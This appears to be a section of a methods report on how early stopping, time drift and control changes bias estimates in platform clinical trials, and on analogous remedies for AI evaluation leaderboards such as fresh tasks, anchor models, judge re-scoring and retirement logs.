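The adjustment for drift would probably fail too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unsanctioned AI use by control participants as a threat to such trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that search engines increasingly include AI, so even participants who follow the rules may get some help from it. Later control groups could therefore do better than earlier ones, while people who already had model A might improve little.

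If the control group improved by 0.15 standard deviations and model A's users did not improve at all, the unequal drift would add 0.0375 to model B's estimated effect. The bias from stopping would bring the total error to about 0.06, which is more than half of the estimate's standard error. Most of that error would come from drift.

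## How can the bias be avoided or corrected, and at what cost?

Researchers can avoid the bias by leaving out every patient whose results influenced the decision on whether to stop Arm 1, or they can keep those patients and subtract an estimate of the bias. Leaving patients out makes the trial's estimates less precise. Operators of AI evaluation pools can usually replace the lost data, so leaving data out is more attractive for them.

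### Leaving out the old controls

The simplest remedy is to compare Arm 2 only with its concurrent controls, as the FDA recommends for the main comparison. If the interim analysis takes place as Arm 2 joins, this avoids all the bias from early stopping. However, with 150 patients per arm and period, it raises the standard error from 0.108 to 0.115 and lowers the chance of detecting an effect of 0.32 standard deviations from 84% to 79%.

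*Causal Survival Analysis in Platform Trials with Non-Concurrent Controls* (2026) also recommends concurrent controls, for trials that measure the time until an event such as death. It allows older controls in secondary analyses but warns that a wrong model of the outcome can bias the estimate and invalidate its confidence interval.

This remedy works less well if the interim analysis comes after Arm 2 has joined, because some concurrent controls then influence the stopping decision. Researchers could instead use only patients who joined after the interim analysis. If the analysis takes place halfway through period 2, this leaves 75 patients per group and raises the standard error to 0.163.

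Stopping Arm 1 can also reintroduce bias from drift. Suppose the control arm recruits √2 times as many patients as each drug arm while two drugs are in the trial, and the same number once only one is left. If Arm 1 stops halfway through period 2, Arm 2 recruits 75 patients before the stop and 75 after, while the control arm recruits 106 and then 75. The second half of the period therefore supplies 50% of Arm 2's patients but only 41% of the controls. If outcomes improve by 0.15 standard deviations between the halves, a simple comparison overstates Arm 2's effect by 0.013 standard deviations. The remedy is again to compare the groups within each half, as *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends* recommends.

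### Subtracting an estimate of the bias

Krotka and colleagues propose a correction that lets researchers keep the old controls. They adapt a method that John Whitehead published in 1986 for trials that can stop early. If Arm 1 stopped, Arm 2's estimate needs no correction. If Arm 1 continued, the mean-adjusted estimator is

corrected estimate = period-adjusted estimate − estimated conditional bias.

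The formula for the conditional bias requires the sample sizes, the standard deviation of the outcome, the stopping bounds and Arm 1's true effect. Krotka and colleagues treat all of these as known except Arm 1's effect, which researchers must estimate from the trial.

Arm 1's lead in period 1 is a poor estimate to use in the formula, because under a futility rule it is too large on average when the arm continues. When luck inflates the lead, the arm's risk of stopping seems smaller than it was, so the formula underestimates the bias.

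Krotka and colleagues compared four ways of estimating Arm 1's effect. The next table shows their results for the example with 150 patients per arm and period, in which Arm 1 has no effect and stops if it is behind. The conditional bias to be removed is 0.023.

| Data used to estimate Arm 1's effect | Average correction | Bias left in Arm 2's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 only | 0.012 | +0.011 |
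| Both periods | 0.017 | +0.006 |
| Period 2 only | 0.026 | −0.003 |
| Both periods, corrected for selection (CUMVUE) | 0.025 | −0.002 |

Patients in period 2 joined after the decision, so their results give an unbiased estimate of Arm 1's lead, but using them alone wastes the data from period 1. The conditional uniform minimum variance unbiased estimator (CUMVUE) uses data from both periods and is still unbiased. It works in three steps.

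1. Calculate Arm 1's lead over the control group for the whole trial.
2. Consider every combination of a period 1 lead and a period 2 lead that would produce this overall lead and would have let Arm 1 continue.
3. Average the period 2 leads over these combinations, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

The average has no bias, because each period 2 lead is an unbiased estimate, and it varies less than a single period 2 lead does. In the example, with L for the overall lead and s for the standard error of the interim lead, the result is

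estimate of Arm 1's effect = L − (s/√2) × φ(x)/Φ(x), where x = √2 × L/s.

If Arm 1 leads by 0.100 over the whole trial, the CUMVUE is 0.083. The estimated bias for Arm 2 is then 0.012, and subtracting it from a period-adjusted estimate of 0.300 gives 0.288.

Both of the better versions overcorrect slightly because chance errors in Arm 1's estimated effect do not quite cancel. Underestimating the effect raises the estimated bias more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

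### Repeating the interim decision in a bootstrap

The correction is itself uncertain, so the usual formula for the standard error no longer applies. Krotka and colleagues use a bootstrap, which simulates repetitions of a trial by drawing patients at random from those who took part, and the same patient can be drawn more than once.

1. Draw new samples of the period 1 patients in Arm 1 and the control group, and repeat the interim analysis on them.
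2. If Arm 1 would have stopped, discard these samples and start again.
3. If it would have continued, draw new samples of the period 2 patients in all three groups and calculate the corrected estimate for Arm 2.
4. Repeat until there are 1,000 estimates, and take their variance.

Without step 2, the bootstrap would include simulated trials in which Arm 1 stopped, even though the correction applies only when Arm 1 continued. The researchers then divide the corrected estimate by its standard error and compare the result with 1.96, as in an ordinary test.

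### How well the correction works

Krotka and colleagues tested the estimator in 41 scenarios, first with an ineffective Arm 2 and then with one whose true effect was 0.32 standard deviations. They ran each simulation 100,000 times. Arm 1 stopped if it was behind or if its lead exceeded an efficacy bound, which was about 2.8 standard errors in the main design. They varied Arm 1's effect and the group sizes, and simulated trials without drift and with drift that followed a straight line, a single step, a seasonal wave or a random walk.

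The correction greatly reduced both the marginal and the conditional bias. The versions that relied on period 1 data left considerable bias, especially the one that used only period 1. The period 2 version and the CUMVUE left a slight marginal bias when Arm 1 had about a 50% chance of continuing. With the CUMVUE, the false positive rate among trials where Arm 1 continued stayed within simulation error of 2.5% in all the main scenarios. The pattern and strength of the drift made no difference, as expected when it affects all arms equally.

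In almost every scenario, the corrected estimates had a smaller root mean squared error than estimates from concurrent controls alone. But the two less biased versions usually had a larger error than the uncorrected estimator, because estimating the bias adds noise. The exceptions were trials where Arm 1 rarely continued. In those trials, the uncorrected estimator was so biased that correcting the bias reduced the error by more than the noise increased it.

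The corrected test also had more power than an analysis of concurrent controls, though the gain was notably smaller than the gain from period adjustment in trials without an interim analysis. For the example in the table, the root mean squared error with the CUMVUE is 0.111, about midway between 0.108 without the correction and 0.115 with concurrent controls. Compared with using only concurrent controls, this is equivalent to adding about 11 patients to each of the two groups, whereas using the old controls without an interim analysis is equivalent to adding 21. The chance of detecting an effect of 0.32 would be roughly 82%.

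Saving those 11 patients per group depends on several assumptions. The correction needs a stopping rule that researchers wrote down and followed, and it doesn't protect against unequal drift. Krotka and colleagues derived it for two treatments and one interim analysis, held when Arm 2 joins. For a trial that can recruit 11 more patients per group, concurrent controls seem the better choice for the main analysis. The correction is more useful in rare diseases, or as a check on how much the old controls change the result.

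### When the control arm changes

When a successful treatment becomes the new control, the remaining treatments must outperform it, and researchers also have to decide whether to count the patients from before the change. Covid-19 had no standard treatment when RECOVERY began, so the trial changed its control once a treatment had proved superior. STAMPEDE changed its control because standard care changed during the trial.

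*Design of platform trials with a change in the control treatment arm* (Greenstreet, Jaki and colleagues, 2025) examines this choice for trials in which all treatments start together. When one treatment becomes the control, none of the others can have been doing better at that point, or one of them would have become the control instead. Keeping the old data therefore starts each remaining treatment at a deficit, part of which may be due to chance.

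They prove that keeping the old data can never increase a remaining treatment's chance of beating the new control, provided that the later efficacy bounds and any futility bounds are not negative. This also holds for treatments no better than the new control, so keeping the data reduces false positives.

Their numerical example uses the design of TAILoR, a trial of three doses of telmisartan in people with HIV, with 43 patients per arm in each of two stages. In the worst case, where a treatment was about 0.5 standard deviations better than the new control, keeping the old data lowered its chance of being found better by more than 50 percentage points. Discarding the old data raised the false positive rate by at most 1.4 percentage points.

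The large loss is also rare. With 43 patients per arm, a treatment that is 0.5 standard deviations better than another has about a 1% chance of being behind it at the interim analysis. The best treatment usually becomes the control, so the two approaches differed by at most 1.7 percentage points in their chance of finding it at some point in the trial.

Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that researchers will often do better to start a new trial within the same organisation, although this means more paperwork. This conclusion does not fully apply to trials where treatments join at different times. In one of their two examples of such a trial, keeping the old data could increase power.

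*Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* adds that replacing the control can itself cause a sudden shift in outcomes. It suggests considering a stratified analysis, which keeps data from before and after the change separate.

### Options that only AI pools have

The operator of an AI evaluation pool can prevent the bias instead of estimating it, by continuing to run weak models for as long as they are available and someone pays for the computing. A clinical trial can't do the same, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients a drug that looks useless just to measure drift.

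The next table shows the errors in a new model's lead over the baseline. It uses the same example as before, in which the baseline and an equally good earlier model each produce 150 results per round, and conditions shift by 0.15 standard deviations between rounds. Where there are two values, the first applies if the earlier model led the baseline in the first round, and the second applies if it trailed.

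| Remedy | Error left from drift | Error left from stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the baseline on the same tasks | 0 | +0.046 or −0.046 |
| Rerun the baseline on fresh tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the earlier model whatever its score, and adjust for drift | 0 | +0.023 or −0.023 |
| Re-score all stored answers with one judge, then pool | 0 if the judge caused all the drift | +0.023 or −0.023 |
| Adjust for drift, then subtract the estimated bias | 0 | About −0.002 if the earlier model stayed, otherwise 0 |

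The paired values average zero, so those remedies have no marginal bias. But the conditional bias remains for a reader who knows that the earlier model beat the baseline. The first row assumes that the tasks are a sample from a broader set and that one model's strengths on particular tasks are unrelated to another's.

### Rerunning the baseline on fresh tasks

Fresh tasks remove both errors because they played no part in the earlier decision. If only the existing tasks matter, rerunning the baseline on those is enough. To limit reruns, the operator can run the baseline once for each batch of new models, although the baseline's chance error then affects every comparison in that batch.

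Fresh tasks are easiest to supply when a computer can generate them. In *DynT2I-Eval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked image generators using continually generated new prompts. They split 14,845 image descriptions into parts such as subject, environment and lighting, which can be recombined into about a trillion possible prompts for each kind of test. Ranking 12 models over 250 rounds took about 48 hours for each of three measures of quality.

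Scores from different rounds are no longer directly comparable once the prompts change, so Wang and colleagues compare models in pairs on the same prompts and update each model's rating after every batch. This corrects for prompts that are harder for every model, but the ratings still include the results of earlier rounds. If the operator retired models for low ratings, luck from those rounds would remain in the ratings of their former opponents.

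Rerunning a model also requires knowing how the operator ran it the first time. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, tested this with models that predict time series, such as electricity demand. They reran four models from the leaderboard GIFT-Eval after cutting the history each one received to 512 time steps. The error rose by 15.3% for two models and 6.2% for a third, while the top ten models on the same tasks were only 11.8% apart. The leaderboard does not record how much history each model received, so an operator who reran an old baseline with different settings could mistake the resulting change in error for drift.

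### Keeping references on a schedule

An operator can compare each new model with a fixed set of reference models, or anchors, instead of rerunning everything. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind for translation between Japanese and English. A new model translates 70 texts, and a judge model compares each translation with one from each of the 20 anchors. These 1,400 comparisons cost about $7.

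A Bradley-Terry fit combines these results with stored comparisons among the anchors. Each new model gets its own fit, so adding or removing other new models cannot change its score. No anchor is removed because of a bad result, so the weight of the stored data doesn't depend on luck, and stopping causes no marginal bias.

Lin and Lensenmayer did use scores to choose the anchors. From nearly 200 models, they picked 20 whose win rates were spread fairly evenly between about 2% and 96%. This probably causes less error than picking the 20 best, since a model in the middle of the range is as likely to have been unlucky as lucky. Any remaining error is the same for every new model, so it has little effect on their order.

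A frozen set becomes less useful as models improve. The strongest anchor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 9.94 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 10. A new model that won three of four comparisons with it would score about 9.97, so the scale leaves little room to show progress. Comparisons with weak anchors also give little information about a strong model's rating. One that the new model has a 95% chance of winning gives only about a fifth as much information as an even contest.

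The operator must therefore replace anchors from time to time, and can avoid stopping bias by following a schedule, such as replacing the oldest five every year whatever their scores. ForecastBench similarly drops models from its difficulty estimate by age. The schedule is safer with open-weight models, because a company might switch off a hosted model sooner if it had scored badly.

JP-TL-Bench uses version numbers to show when scores remain comparable. A small correction keeps the same anchors, while a major new version starts a scale that is not directly comparable with the old one. Redoing all roughly 14,000 stored comparisons among the anchors would cost about $66 at the prices Lin and Lensenmayer give. At that price, an operator could also re-score the old anchors under each new version to show readers how the scales relate.

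### Collecting new results after a selection

If a company publishes its best variant, or an operator promotes the top scorer to be the baseline, new results only gradually dilute the excess in the old score. Discarding the old results removes the excess at once but makes the score noisier. Suppose a company tested identical variants with 3,000 votes each, and the one it published has since received 3,000 new votes. A rating based on the new votes alone has a typical error of about 6 points. Including the old votes reduces the error to about 4.5 points if the company tested two variants, but raises it to about 8 if it tested 50. Discarding the old votes gives the more accurate score if the company tested about a dozen variants or more.

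An operator could instead estimate the excess and subtract it, as the mean-adjusted estimator does in a trial. But the excess depends on both the number of variants and how much they really differ. Collecting new votes makes that estimate unnecessary.

### Fixing the judge and freezing old versions

Replacing an automated judge can shift every score, so an operator should keep one judge as long as possible and re-score old answers when the judge has to change. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) set out a procedure for this in *M-GATE*. In their translation test, each AI model translates English sentences into another language and back, and three judge models rate how much of the meaning survives.

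Burkert and colleagues store all the translations. When a company withdraws one of the judges, they plan to replace it with a successor from the same company, after checking that the successor agrees with the remaining judges and with human experts. They then re-score the stored translations with the new panel and label the results with a new panel version. They keep the old scores unchanged under the old version and never mix scores from different panels in one leaderboard.

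If re-scoring everything is not feasible, they would re-score a sample and correct for the average difference between the panels. This requires less scoring but is riskier, because an average correction would not fix a shift that varies with quality, like the new Gemma judge's.

Version numbers also don't correct selection bias. For its main translation score, M-GATE uses the 50 English sentences, out of 100, on which four recent strong models had the lowest average score. Some are hard for every model, but others were included because those four did badly on them by chance or share a particular weakness. The four models' scores on this subset are therefore probably too low compared with those of later models. Freezing the subset preserves this error. Rerunning the four models would remove the part due to chance variation between runs, but not the part due to Burkert and colleagues' choice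 of sentences.

M-GATE's grammar test shows how strongly the choice of test items can bias scores. It uses sentences chosen because they had misled at least two models from a fixed panel. Two panel members, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o, later ranked among the lowest scorers. Burkert and colleagues explain that this selection pushes the scores of panel members, and of models that make similar mistakes, below chance.

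The test items are private, which makes it harder for companies to train on them but also prevents outsiders from reproducing a score exactly. Burkert and colleagues do not rotate the items, so exposure grows as they send the same sentences to more companies for testing. Replacing the items regularly would reduce both this exposure and the errors from reused tasks, but professional linguists would have to do more work for each new set.

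### Recording retirements and replaying the leaderboard

Correcting for a retirement decision requires knowing how the operator made it. A useful log would include the date of each retirement, the reason, the rule, the scores and number of results at the time, and the retired model's individual results. Keeping this log takes little work, but a precise public rule might encourage companies to time their releases around it.

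Sikder and Pillutla replayed the public version histories of four forecasting leaderboards to check whether adding new models reordered existing ones. In what they call the bystander test, they took the models that were already in the top ten at each update and whose own files had not changed, and counted the pairs that swapped places. They skipped updates that changed the evaluation tasks.

They found 43 such swaps, in 31 of 226 updates. In one week in September 2026, three new submissions to GIFT-Eval reversed the order of three existing models. This happened because models were ranked by their average rank across datasets. If a new model places between two existing models on one dataset, the worse of the two drops a place on that dataset and the better one does not. A few such changes can swap two models whose average ranks are close.

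Rules that score each model only on its own errors produced no swaps. Switching to such a rule requires no new data, but it does not remove drift or stopping bias. Even when newcomers don't affect a model's score, the score can be too high because the model's maker picked the luckiest variant, or no longer comparable because the test conditions changed.

Sikder and Pillutla also calculated the smallest difference each leaderboard can reliably detect. GIFT-Eval's 97 test configurations come from only 28 datasets, and its smallest detectable difference is 6.8 places in average rank. Neighbouring models in the top ten are typically 0.91 places apart, and detecting that gap would require about 48 times as many datasets. Correcting a small stopping bias would therefore do little to make the ranking of models this close reliable.

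A replay cannot show what a retirement did to the ranking, because the retired model produced no further results. An operator could estimate the effect by adapting the bootstrap used for trials. The operator would simulate votes from the current ratings, apply its own retirement rule, add the later models and refit the ratings, then repeat this many times and average the errors.

A more direct test would be to keep a random half of the models that meet the retirement rule and collect another 3,000 votes on each. Comparing each model's rating at the time of the decision with its rating from the new votes alone would show how much of its poor result was bad luck. If models close to the cut-off are rated 5 points too low on average, testing about 20 of them would probably be enough to detect the error. The drawback is that visitors would see weak models more often for a while.
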